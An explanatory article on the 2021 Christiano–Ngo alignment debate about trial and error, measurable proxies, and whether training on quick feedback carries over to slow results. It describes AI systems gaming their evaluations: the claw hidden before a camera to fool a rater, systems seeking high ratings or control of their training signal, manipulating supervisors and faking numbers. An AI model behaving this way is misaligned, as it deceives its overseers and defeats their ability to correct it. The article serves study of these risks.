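# Whether AI systems that understand the world still need trial and error, and how training on quick feedback carries over to slow results

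## The question and where it came from

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay on how the development of AI could go badly, begins its argument with a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. They can also build a good predictive model of Bob and search for the actions that would lead him to vote for her. Someone might instead want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, that is, whether her election would help bring about the kind of society he wants. No quick experiment shows whether that help was any good. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their makers intend), concluded that nobody can give this help by trial and error, and that the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should lead to a good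 outcome.

Trial and error here means trying many options and keeping what scores well, without needing to know why it works. Christiano expected machine learning to make this method far more powerful, and so to favour the goals that suit it. In 2021 another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, objected that a system that understands the world does not need to work that way, and that developers can train it on tasks with quick results and then move it to tasks with slow ones. Christiano answered that the developers would still be choosing the system by trial and error. This disagreement matters because much of the work people would most like AI to do well, such as shaping a health policy or directing a research programme, has results that appear late or never become clear.

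### Getting what you measure

The dispute grew out of "You get what you measure", Part I of Christiano's essay. He gives five pairs of goals there. In each pair, one goal is easy to measure and the other is similar but harder to measure.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
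| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

People already find the goals on the left easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions, which requires a way to score the results. Someone pursuing a goal on the right, such as helping Bob, can still learn from experience, but only if they understand what that experience means. The advantage that machine learning gives to measurable goals adds to the existing pressures on institutions to pursue what they can measure. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want have real power over where society goes. Christiano expects that power to shrink in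 comparison with "new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error", until society's direction depends more on easily measured goals than on human intentions.

One of the two methods for persuading Bob already involves understanding, since it relies on a predictive model of him. Both methods fall on the same side of Christiano's distinction because a vote is quick and easy to check, which gives both the experiment and the search a definite goal.

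People will try to harness this power through proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the police count 500. A programme that prevents a tenth of all crime brings the count down to 450. A programme that makes reporting so tiresome that only 40 per cent of victims bother brings it down to 400, and would still bring it down to 440 if crime rose to 1,100. Any search scored on the count alone will rank the second programme higher. Perhaps none of three options would exploit the gap between reports and crimes, but some of three million probably would, which is why the same proxy becomes less reliable as the search becomes more powerful.

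Delay makes it harder to choose a proxy. *First Principles First*, a short piece on the programmer Kent Beck's website, describes the trade-off for managers of software teams. A manager can count lines of code or hours worked immediately, but anyone can inflate those numbers. Impact and profit are closer to what the manager wants and harder to distort, but they take longer to observe.

Christiano expects the same divergence across society. Corporations will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and eventually the profit will come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want to affect the world will end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have. Police forces will lower complaints and raise the reported sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Legislators will pass laws that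 seem to address problems, while the public becomes less able to perceive those problems.

He grants that for a while people will notice all this, improve the proxies and add restrictions. But as the whole becomes more complex, correcting it also becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and needs its own trial and error. That process has its own easily measured objective, "potentially over longer timescales". A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for some time, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

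Christiano supports his argument with illustrations. He does not measure how fast the gap widens or give a probability for each step, and a later reviewer who found the stories compelling acknowledged that they have little concrete detail. The essay describes what happens if people fail to solve alignment, and Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He added that Part I does not depend on machines killing people. Developers could probably train systems to do whatever leads to videos that people rate as acceptable, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that such a halfway state would last. He thought that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and undo the damage, and that people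 who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else.

### How developers train a model

The argument depends on how machine learning uses a score. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two broad stages.

In pretraining, the model receives enormous amounts of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The training program computes a loss,

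L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability that the model assigned to it. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually came next. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Nobody has to wait for an outcome, because the text already contains the right answer. Predicting text about people, programs and institutions requires a fair amount of information on how they behave, so pretraining is a plausible source of what researchers call a world model: an internal representation that lets a system predict what its actions would lead to.

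Post-training follows, and often includes reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a score. The score may come from an automatic test, from a human rater, or from a second model that predicts what human raters would say. In one simple version, the change in the parameters after an attempt y at a task x is proportional to

(R(y) − b) ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x),

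where R(y) is the score of the attempt and b is the average score. Say the model writes a program eight times, and two of the eight pass the tests and score 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25. Each passing attempt then gets a weight of +0.75, which makes it more likely next time, and each failing attempt gets −0.25, which makes it less likely. This is trial and error in a pure form: the update contains no account of why the two programs worked.

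The balance between the training stages matters for the dispute because a score plays a much larger part in reinforcement learning than in predicting text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis with contributions from over 100 AI experts. According to heise online's summary of it, *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in ability come increasingly from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other techniques.

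### Where the trial and error happens

Trial and error can occur in three places, one of which is training, and much of the dispute depends on which place a speaker means.

In training, gradient descent adjusts a system towards whatever scored well. After training, the system may use trial and error in its own work. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. A campaign agent sends voters like Bob ten different letters and keeps the one that moves the most votes. Developers and institutions also use trial and error when they choose among systems. A laboratory trains several versions and releases the one with the best evaluations, or a company tries two automated sales departments and keeps the one that brings in more money. Part II of Christiano's essay mentions both gradient descent and engineers' tweaking of an automated company as forms of trial and error.

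An AI system that can do a task without trial and error may still have been produced by it. It might plan a vaccination campaign correctly on the first attempt, without experiments, because it was trained on millions of scored attempts and its laboratory discarded five weaker versions. Ngo's objection concerns how the finished system works, while Christiano's reply concerns how people arrive at that system. Both could be right, and the disagreement would then be about how selection by trial and error affects the goals of a system that no longer needs it.

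### Long tasks and long feedback loops

"Long-term" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to a task's horizon or its feedback loop. The horizon is the task's length, in steps or in time. The feedback loop is the time from an action to a usable signal of how well the action turned out. A program that would take a skilled person sixteen hours to write has a long horizon, but tests may check it in a minute. A one-year business plan shows its result after a year, however fast the planner thinks. A doctor can write a prescription in seconds and learn only after a decade whether it prevented a heart attack.

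The feedback loop limits training more than the horizon does. A test that takes one minute allows 1,440 successive rounds of attempt and correction in a day, not counting the time the attempts take. A plan that takes a year to show its result allows one round a year. Running ten thousand such plans in parallel yields more data per round but doesn't make the next round come sooner. So a system's success on ever longer programming tasks is evidence about its horizon, but it doesn't show how the system would do where feedback is slow.

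A slow signal also differs from a bad one, because waiting solves only the problem of slowness. In ten years anybody will be able to look up that year's reported crime, but it will be as poor a guide to actual crime as it is today. Bob may never find out whether Alice's election helped to create the society he wanted.

### The exchange of 2021

On 19 January 2021, Ngo posted a survey of risks that do not depend on AI systems being autonomous agents with general abilities, and he included Part I of Christiano's essay among them. He took Christiano to mean that competition would push companies and governments into using narrow systems, each trained on some easily measured quantity, and he found that hard to believe. He pointed out that extortion is profitable only if the extortionist avoids prison, and that it is hard to see how anyone would train a narrow system on a signal as delayed as an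 arrest several months later. He argued that to push a simple measure to an extreme against creative human opposition, a system would need to reason about the world roughly as broadly as people do.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, or agents from other systems. Ngo then asked whether the systems in Part I have the same detailed understanding of the world that the essay describes in Part II, and Christiano said they do. Ngo added a note to his post saying that he had misread the essay and no longer fully endorsed that section, and he removed the section from the copy on another forum. Later in the discussion, he wrote that he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it.

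The correction answered Ngo's complaint about narrow systems but led to a better objection. If the systems in Part I understand the world in detail, it is no longer clear why they would be limited to what trial and error can achieve, or why they would prefer goals that are easy to measure.

This raises three questions. Can understanding replace trial and error, or does a system need experience of an unfamiliar situation however good its world model is? Will a system trained on tasks scored within minutes also do well on tasks whose results take a year? And if the ability does carry over, is the goal the system learned with it biased towards what people can measure? A favourable answer to the second question does not settle the third, because a system might be as skilled at decade-long tasks as at week-long ones and still use that skill to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime.

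## The case that a system which understands can skip trial and error

Christiano wrote that nobody can help Bob by trial and error, because the helper has to understand what they are doing. Ngo asked whether the systems in Part I have a detailed understanding of the world, and added that if they do, they already meet this condition. A system that knows how elections work, what Alice's policies would lead to and what Bob cares about could reason its way to useful advice, without first testing many kinds of advice on many people like Bob.

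Ngo accepted that developers need trial and error to train such a system, but most of the tasks in Christiano's essay give feedback too slowly for that. So he expected developers to teach the system to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops and then use it on the slow ones. He saw little reason for a system trained this way to have a strong bias towards easily measured goals on the slow tasks.

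Ngo compared this with what people do in an unfamiliar field. Suppose a hospital hires someone who has never worked in one and asks her to make going home less frightening for elderly patients. She asks what frightens them, tries something, hears from a nurse that she has misunderstood, and soon has a fair idea of what the hospital wants, without anyone giving her a number to maximise. Ngo argued that people who receive tasks and feedback in words quickly learn sophisticated concepts and pursue them, not just the concepts that are easy to measure. As Christiano objected, the comparison is better evidence about learning than about motives, because the new employee presumably wanted to do the job before she arrived.

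### Understanding and transfer

The argument treats understanding and transfer as closely related, for reasons Ngo gives in other work. His *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes two ways an agent can come to do many tasks well. Its developers can optimise it for each task, or it can generalise from earlier experience and handle a new task with little or no specific training. In a podcast interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb. Those rules are not enough when surroundings vary, data is scarce or tasks are long, and the system has to learn more from less experience. If that is right, much of what helps a system with unfamiliar tasks also helps it with longer ones.

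He also told Filan that, as a rough guide, each tenfold increase in the time over which a system can act competently should be about as hard as the one before. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes, and a year is 365 times as long as a day, so on this guess, progressing from day-long tasks to year-long ones should be about as hard as progressing from five-minute tasks to day-long ones. This intuition does not cover the separate difficulty that a year-long plan may give no usable feedback until the end.

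Success at a hard task is also an unreliable sign of understanding. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written some months after the exchange with Christiano, Ngo observes that AI systems have met several of the field's grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need. A system could therefore do impressively on scored tasks and still lack the kind of understanding his argument requires.

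### Why a measurable goal has no obvious long version

Christiano asked whether Ngo really thought that a system which predicts accurately over periods of 1, 10 and 100 minutes would have little reason to do so over 1,000. Ngo replied that prediction might be an exception, because it is a very natural concept and carries over easily from simulations to reality. He thought most of the essay's goals differed from prediction, because pursuing them for longer means doing an entirely different task.

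His main example was crime. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. A police department can do little more in ten minutes than ignore the phone, but over ten years it can change how officers treat victims, which offences it pursues and what the law requires people to report. Ngo said the same of wealth and knowledge. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing new scientific research.

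This is why he called the long version of such a goal underspecified. Imagine a system that has learned to keep the count of reported crimes low during ten-minute exercises. Its scores are consistent with several goals: lowering the count for this shift, lowering it for as long as the department exists, or keeping the duty sergeant from complaining. These goals lead to the same actions in the exercises but different actions over ten years, and the training data give no reason to prefer one of them. So a developer should not expect the system to start the slow task with "reduce reported crime" as its settled aim.

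Ngo thought "follow instructions" was much better specified than "reduce reports of crime", because developers can vary the examples so widely. A system might write a letter, repair a program, plan a journey and tidy a simulated room. A goal such as keeping a count low fits one of these tasks but fails on the others, so fewer goals fit them all. Pretraining on text also provides a lot of information about what people mean by their requests. He expected that developers could supply enough examples, mostly simulated, to pin down "follow instructions" reasonably well, but not "reduce reports of crime". A ten-year task would then be one more instruction for the system to follow. Since people can ask for less crime as easily as for fewer reports of crime, a general motive to follow instructions has no strong bias towards what people can measure.

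He told Filan that, to a first approximation, an aligned system is an obedient one, meaning that it follows the intention of an instruction, not just its literal wording, and then waits for the next one.

The proposal in the discussion was to take a large language model such as GPT-3, give it instructions in ordinary language, and reward it whenever a person thinks it has succeeded. This reward leaves a gap in the argument. Varied examples rule out goals that fail on some of the tasks, but the goal of doing whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly fits every task, because the rating is the reward. Christiano proposed this goal, or rating-seeking, as a natural reading of "follow instructions". Ngo had thought Christiano was predicting narrow goals such as reducing reported crime, and he conceded that rating-seeking was more plausible because a system could learn it in many kinds of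 training. The underspecification argument is therefore strong against narrow goals but much weaker against rating-seeking.

### Measurements for training and measurements for judging

Ngo had another reason to doubt that systems would pursue what people measure. People measure for two purposes, and he called a measurement type one if people can make it easily enough to use it as feedback in training, and type two if they can make it easily enough to learn whether a deployed system is doing a good job. Training feedback has to be very easy to collect, so many more things are measurable in the second sense than in the first.

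In the earlier example of the city, the daily police count could be a type-one measurement, and a yearly survey asking residents about every crime they suffered, reported or not, would be a type-two measurement. If a system brought the count down to 440 by discouraging reports while crime rose to 1,100, the survey would show the rise. Ngo claimed that such a system would not game the survey, even if it pursued its training signal over much longer periods, because nobody had trained it on surveys. This claim is about the system's motive, since a system with a detailed understanding of the world would know how surveys work and could probably distort the results if it had a reason to.

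Another participant guessed that a type-two measurement could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a type-one measurement. At the higher figure, the money that buys a million training scores buys a hundred evaluations of a deployed system. Ngo expected people to spend heavily on those evaluations, with whole academic disciplines and thousands of full-time researchers studying the effects of the most powerful systems for years. He also wanted type-two measurements to include the evidence that leads people to withdraw a system, such as harm they notice only after long use.

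Ngo then used the difference between training and evaluation as evidence about a system's motives. Suppose a system is trained only on hour-long tasks with quick ratings, then does well in a ten-year study. A system that aimed only at quick ratings would have no reason to do well there. A system that follows instructions would have a reason, and so would one that aims to please every future evaluator, including kinds it has never met, though Ngo considered that a very particular motive. The more the evaluation differs from the training, he argued, the fewer motives would lead a system to do well on both and still go against what people would want on reflection.

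Christiano answered that people will keep the systems that do well on type-two measurements, and so will select for such systems anyway. Ngo thought this selection was very weak. He argued that almost all human optimisation comes from deliberate design together with trial and error over days or weeks, and very little from trial and error over a year, because it is so slow. A laboratory that compares eight systems and keeps the best can do so about 520 times in ten years if each comparison takes a week, but only ten times if each takes a year. If systems that behave well over a week also behave well over a year, he would therefore attribute this to the design of the training, or suspect the systems of deliberate deception, before he attributed it to selection by yearly results.

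He also argued that pursuing an easy measure helps an organisation only if its success depends on people who look at that measure. When success depends on actual results instead, a company that aims at revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims at sustainable revenue growth. This fits poorly with his view of slow selection, since bankruptcy is a slow form of trial and error. The point is more convincing if managers foresee the bankruptcy and change course, which again requires understanding.

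### What the system can see during training

Ngo's argument against rating-seeking is about the information a system receives while it learns. In the reinforcement learning update described earlier, the model receives the instruction as part of its input, the task x. The score R(y) enters the update only after the attempt, and the model never has to receive it.

Ngo imagined a system that receives an instruction, talks with the person to clarify the concepts involved, carries out the task, and only then gets a reward. Everything it deals with along the way concerns what the person wants. For most of its training it may have no concept of reward, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness without giving them a concept of fitness. But it will have a concept of human intentions, which predict the reward very well, so he thought its goals would more naturally form around those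 intentions. He added that developers could show the system its rewards, but that hiding them would be safer and more useful.

He granted that this argument has a weakness, because a system that fools the evaluator gets more reward when the instruction and the rating conflict. Suppose two versions of a system do equally well on 990 tasks out of 1,000, and a misleading answer would satisfy the rater on the other ten. The version that looks for such openings can collect ten extra rewards, and training will favour it. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo recall an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as if the claw was grasping the ball.

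Ngo answered that a system will be bad at fooling people during most of its training, so for that time obeying them will be the more reliable way to earn reward. He was optimistic that its core motives would form around obedience. He later gave Filan the example of dog breeding. In some abstract sense, breeders' selection rewards a dog that takes over the world, but it has not pushed dogs' motives in that direction. Likewise, the behaviour that would earn the most reward may have little to do with what a system learns to want.

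He made this argument tentatively. He called his intuitions fuzzy and said he had no strong opinion on how likely rating-seeking was. He also complained that much of the debate relied on the idea of a "natural" generalisation, which nobody, as far as he knew, had worked out.

### What Ngo did not claim

Ngo still saw risks in advanced AI. He thought developers could not supply enough examples to teach a motive like reducing reports of crime, but he wrote in the same comment that they could supply enough to encourage influence-seeking, the pursuit of power over people and events. He expected a misaligned system that did well on type-two measurements to do so mainly by deception, and he found it hard to picture a system deceiving people in this way without deciding to take over directly. He disputed the slow drift towards measurable goals described in Part I of Christiano's essay, but he took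 the influence-seeking systems of Part II seriously. When Filan asked how much of his concern about existential risk from AI was about alignment, he said roughly half, with another quarter about failures of governance related to alignment.

### How his later work changed the argument

Ngo's later writing keeps the idea of transfer but gives less reason to expect it to produce good motives. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point to InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English during training and then also followed them in French. They suggest that a more advanced system might similarly learn a goal of following instructions that extends to longer tasks than any in its training.

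They are less confident that slow tasks will stay out of training, and mention that developers might train systems directly on work such as scientific research or running a large organisation. Ngo had already called this plausible in 2021, but he thought a system would need robust motives before it could find rewards that arrive so late, and that the extra training would be too limited to change those motives much. In the interview with Filan, he was more worried about how long tasks would affect a system's goals. He said a highly competent system must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods, and he had seen no way to apply that pressure without making the system care about long-term results.

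Tallinn and Ngo restate the hope that rewarding a system for following a wide range of instructions will give it a general motive to follow them, but they also give a reason to doubt this. In a virtual world full of traps, a system rewarded for each completed instruction will learn to avoid the traps, whether it values survival as a means to its task or for its own sake. The two motives earn almost the same reward. Developers could tell them apart by sometimes ordering the system into a trap, but they would have to anticipate every such confusion. Tallinn and Ngo propose that users continually evaluate deployed systems and that developers train later systems on the results. This would provide far more varied data, but it would also turn some type-two measurements into type-one measurements, which would weaken the argument that a system will not game what it was never trained on. Tallinn and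 Ngo expect AI systems to learn by default to influence the people who supervise them.

In 2021 Ngo supposed that a system might lack the concept of reward for a long time. He and his colleagues later wrote that they expect capable systems to know how developers train them and what their supervisors look for, and reported that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions on such matters. A language model can pick up this knowledge from its pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins, so the period of ignorance that Ngo had relied on may never occur. A system can have the concept of reward without wanting reward, but the paper's rule of thumb is that a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes with reward, and where supervisors hold false beliefs, saying what convinces them gets more reward than telling them the truth.

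The paper also qualifies the first step of the 2021 argument, that a system with a detailed understanding knows what it is doing. A system's goals come from training, not from its understanding, because "the model does not select goals by itself." Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a planner that has two learned parts. One part, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. The other, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates the reward in each state. Improving the first part makes the planner's predictions more accurate and its plans more likely to work, but if the second part is biased, the planner pursues the wrong goal more competently. A police system with a perfect model of its city and a reward estimate based on reports could, without any trial and error, find the best way to discourage reporting.

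## The case that developers still choose the system by trial and error

Christiano accepted that the systems in *What failure looks like* understand what they are doing. He replied that only the developers work by trial and error, and that this was enough for his argument. With current methods, developers don't understand what a system is doing, so they choose one by its results, and that choice determines what it will do. This may work for some goals, but he saw no plausible way to get a system that achieves others.

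Suppose a laboratory has built two systems to advise Bob about the election, both with an excellent model of Bob and of politics. One tries to help him work out which candidate would bring about the society he wants, and the other tries to leave him pleased with the conversation. The laboratory asks Bob to rate each conversation out of ten. The pleasing system averages 8.9 and the helpful one, which sometimes tells him things he would rather not hear, averages 8.4, so the laboratory keeps the pleasing system. The laboratory chose between the systems by trial and error, even though neither system used trial and error to decide what to say to Bob. If both systems understood Bob better, the pleasing one might win by a larger margin.

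Christiano limited this claim to current methods. If developers could tell from a model's parameters what it was aiming at, they would no longer depend on scores and could keep the helpful system despite its lower rating.

Ngo had complained that someone could have written a similar essay a few centuries ago, warning that human muscle would lose out to machines. Christiano answered that physical power doesn't obviously serve some long-term goals better than others. Automated reasoning might, because only some goals extend naturally from what developers can train. He expected measurable goals to become easier to pursue than other goals, so that the firms, governments and people who pursue them would control a growing share of resources. He did not deny that people could benefit enormously from automated reasoning, and he was not predicting fiercer competition.

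### From 100 days to 10,000

Christiano called Ngo's point about moving from quick tasks to slow ones the key point, and said his essay had glossed over it. He also expected models to plan over longer periods than those in their training. He listed several ways a model that acts well over 100 days might come to act well over 10,000 days (about 27 years). The dispute depends on which goal the model would keep in each case. A police system, for example, might come out of training with the goal of a low count of reported crimes at the end of 100 days.

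The system might gather money and other kinds of influence, which are useful for almost anything. Whether it has 100 days left or 10,000, it can spend today gathering them and tomorrow follow its plan for one day fewer. It repeats this until only 100 days remain, which is a problem it trained on. The police system would build up its budget, legal powers and political allies for 27 years, then use them to get a low count. Money and allies are as useful for hiding crime as for preventing it, so acquiring them gives the system no reason to change its goal.

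A model could also run a short-term predictor for more steps. If f turns the state of the city today into a forecast for tomorrow, the forecast for n days ahead is

ŝₜ₊ₙ = f(f(… f(sₜ) …)),

with f applied n times. A system that planned over 100 days in this way can plan over 10,000 by applying f a hundred times as often. It then has to rank the possible futures, and if the only ranking it learned in training was by number of reports, it will use that one on day 10,000 too. Christiano made this route conditional on the predictor itself generalising, which is a strong condition. If each simulated day had an independent one in a thousand chance of ruining the forecast, about 90 per cent of the 100-day forecasts would survive, but only one in 22,000 of the 10,000-day forecasts.

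Deduction might avoid this build-up of errors. Christiano observed that it seems to carry over well from a big, messy set of facts to very different ones. A system that had never acted for more than 100 days could therefore work out what would be good over 10,000 days. The police system might deduce that ending hospitals' duty to report stabbings would keep the number of reports down for decades. It could use that conclusion to get fewer reports, but would have no reason to aim for less crime instead.

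People plan a year in months rather than seconds, and a model might learn to do the same. If it has learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours, and so on up to weeks, it might use the same procedure to group weeks into months and months into years. Christiano compared this to extending a sequence on a logarithmic scale, from 1, 2, …, 10 to 11, 12 and 13. The police system would divide a ten-year plan into yearly plans and those into monthly ones. A procedure that had extended "few reports this week" to "few reports this month" would extend it to "few reports this decade" in the same way.

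Christiano thought most possible ways of reasoning are too hard to describe in a list like this, but many of them probably also extend to longer tasks. Developers would not need to know which ones do. They could train the model on 3-second tasks, then 30-second tasks, then 5-minute tasks, and so on, and the methods that fail on longer tasks would gradually drop out. Which goals remain depends on how developers score the tasks. If they score every length of task by the number of crime reports, a method that lowers reports will survive every round, while a method that prevents crime will survive only if it lowers reports about as much.

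Christiano thought that gathering influence, repeated prediction, deduction and abstraction would all lead to the failures in Part I of his essay if the system had started with an easily measured goal. In each case the system gets better at reaching its goal over long periods, but the goal stays the same.

Ngo agreed that these methods would preserve something close to the short-term goal, but pointed out that the goals people want are also close to it. A system that had learned to follow instructions over 100 days could use the same four methods to follow them over 10,000 days. The methods therefore give a reason to doubt that a longer horizon would remove a measurable goal, but no reason to expect the system to have one at the start.

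Christiano also answered part of Ngo's argument that a longer task is a different task. He agreed that maximising wealth over 100 minutes is very different from maximising it over a year, but said the short version is almost useless. Day trading is an exception, because the current market price of the trader's holdings is a good estimate of what they will be worth later. Elsewhere, he expected developers to push towards longer tasks because the short ones have little value. Useful tasks involve preparing for the future and acquiring influence, and once a system can do that over one period, doing it over a longer one should be fairly similar. On this view, a year of police work might be a good guide to ten years of it, even though ten minutes would be a poor one.

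Christiano explained that his frequent advice not to rely on generalisation is for people who design training methods, who should not stake safety on a system generalising the way they hope. For predictions like these about what AI systems will do, he still finds it useful to suppose that they generalise in the natural way.

### Going beyond what people can measure

Christiano agreed that if motives carry over from quick tasks to slow ones, they might do so in the way people want, and that this would be one way to solve alignment. But he thought it "completely unclear" that a system that carries over to longer horizons will also carry over from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

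| | After a week | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| People can check | Bob says he is pleased with the advice | Bob says he is still pleased with it |
| People cannot check | The advice helped Bob understand his choice | The advice helped to bring about the society Bob wants |

In the top row, developers can study how well a system trained on results after a week does on results after ten years. For example, they can train it on ratings collected within a month and test it on ratings collected after a year. They can't test the step from the top row to the bottom row this way, because they have no scored examples in the bottom row, even after a week.

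An important part of Christiano's view is that developers can never train directly for the good outcome, and also cannot compare training techniques to find out which one leads to it. A system that really helps, one that seeks high scores, and one that hides an unrelated goal would all look good over long periods. If a laboratory tried ten techniques and followed each for five years, all ten might get excellent reports.

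A goal can be very long-term and still easy to measure. Ngo had argued that a company aiming for revenue growth is more likely to fail than one aiming for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that earning money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are also easily measured goals, and that firms benefit because these goals follow smoothly from their short-term measures. Non-profit organisations also seem to do better at the parts of their work that a bottom-line figure captures, such as finding donors. Looking further ahead may therefore keep a company from chasing this quarter's revenue, but the goal it pursues instead is still easy to measure.

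Christiano also gave Ngo an easier version of the problem, in which people always judge the system in the same way and only the delay changes. Training uses their judgements after a week, deployment decisions use their judgements after a year, and everyone ultimately cares about their judgement after a hundred years. Christiano thought this much better than the actual situation, because even the final goal is a human evaluation, but he still saw a significant chance of getting systems that worked for a year but not indefinitely. Ngo found it hard to think about a system staying aligned indefinitely, so he preferred to ask whether one that behaves well over a year could become misaligned enough to cause a disaster. He thought a system that people mainly use for individual tasks would have to be quite badly misaligned to carry out a systematic plan to deceive them.

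The same distinction explains why Ngo's argument about well-specified goals did not persuade Christiano. A system that has only done short tasks has no experience of spending ten years either doing what an instruction asks or doing what the instruction-giver would rate highly, so the unfamiliarity of long tasks doesn't favour one over the other. Christiano's informal view was that the rating was better specified. He also expected a system to do significantly worse in training if it followed instructions regardless of what training rewarded.

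Christiano admitted that seeking high ratings is ambiguous too. The system might aim for high values in the gradient update, in the data set, or in the sensor readings that supply the data. As systems become more capable, any of these aims could give them a reason to control the whole path from the world to the training program. Christiano thought that the scenario in Part I of his essay would then gradually turn into the one in Part II, where systems seek influence.

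Ngo mainly replied that a system may have no concept of reward for most of its training. Christiano thought that models were already starting to respond to quirks of the labelling process and could build simple models of how people evaluate them. He could also imagine developers taking a more direct route by training a model in a wide variety of simulated environments, each with its own reward signal. The model would learn to work out how the signal behaves and then to get a lot of reward, and it might want something like reward when it acts in the real world.

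Human motives give some support to both sides. Christiano pointed out that many human desires look like extensions of evolutionary fitness, such as wanting children even in unfamiliar circumstances and caring about what one's legacy will be long after death. Many other desires seem to be accidental by-products. He added that developers could choose training methods much more likely to generalise than evolution was.

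### How far apart the two measurements are

If later evaluations are nearly the same as training feedback, good results in them are weak evidence about a system's motives. The participant who had estimated the difference in cost between the two asked whether later evaluations are closer to training feedback or to what people really want. If they are closer to training feedback, a system that does well in them may simply have learned to do well in training, and Goodhart's law still applies. If they are closer to what people really want, good results are reassuring, because training has only weakly optimized for them.

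Ngo thought the later evaluations would be much closer than the training feedback to what people want, while Christiano expected a much smaller gap between the two. Christiano argued that, almost by definition, people will try to design training that produces good evaluations. Ngo objected that developers reason about the system to design training that meets their true goals. Christiano answered that the later evaluation is their best estimate of whether the system meets those goals, so any choice they base on results has to rely on that estimate, whatever they think during design.

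He also thought slow results would be easier to collect than Ngo assumed. Collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans seemed quite realistic to him. If the results of those plans are already known, developers can use the examples without waiting a year. But the examples are less informative than new trials, because each one records what happened when particular people followed a particular plan, and a new system may propose a plan that nobody has tried.

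Developers could also train a model to predict the later evaluation, then use its predictions, which are available immediately, as a score during training. Christiano thought that predicting an evaluation would often be much easier than doing the work. For example, it may be easier to predict whether auditors will approve of a vaccination campaign next year than to run the campaign. However, the later evaluation would then no longer be independent of the training.

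Christiano suggested that little data might be enough if a model already knows everything it needs to know about the world. Developers would then only have to select its motive, and he thought it quite plausible that this would be a very small change. This answers part of Ngo's claim that selection over years is weak. Choosing the best of eight systems once a year provides at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information a year. That is far too little to teach a system how a city works, but one bit is enough to choose between two motives, provided that the systems differ in motive and the results reveal the difference.

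His most general argument for a small gap was about orders of magnitude. If gradient descent can handle the range from one second to one month, he wrote, it has already covered six orders of magnitude, and getting from one month to two years takes only one more. The arithmetic is about right. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, and two years are 24 months, so

log₁₀ 2,592,000 ≈ 6.4 and log₁₀ 24 ≈ 1.4.

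The last stretch is about 18 per cent of the whole distance on this scale. If each tenfold increase in time is about equally hard, as Ngo guesses, that stretch is also about 18 per cent of the difficulty.

But the argument depends on training already being able to handle feedback that arrives after a month. Its logarithms also reflect only the length of each feedback loop, not how many times developers can repeat it. In two years, they have time for about 63 million successive rounds of one-second feedback, 24 rounds of one-month feedback, or a single round of two-year feedback. Historical data and predictors might make up for some of the difference in the number of rounds.

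New difficulties also don't have to arrive evenly on a logarithmic scale. Between one month and two years, a city may pass a new budget, hold an election and replace its chief of police, and criminals have time to adapt to police tactics. A model trained only on outcomes within a month may have had little chance to learn how these changes interact.

Even a perfect extension from one month to two years would stay within the top row of the table, and Christiano did not claim otherwise. He thought that training feedback and later evaluation are basically the same kind of thing and differ in quantity, whereas what people really want is completely different and hard even to define cleanly. A small gap between the two measurements makes Ngo's transfer easier but its success less reassuring. Christiano was less sure how much long-term data developers would use. He gave a close to 50 per cent chance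 that long-run results would be far too expensive for training.

### Longer performance reviews

Christiano explained more fully how this selection might proceed in a December 2021 interview with Filan. He compared a poorly aligned system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can still do a lot of valuable work, because an employer can arrange the reviews so that doing the job is usually the best way to get a good one. Sometimes the employee will fake numbers or tamper with the evidence instead.

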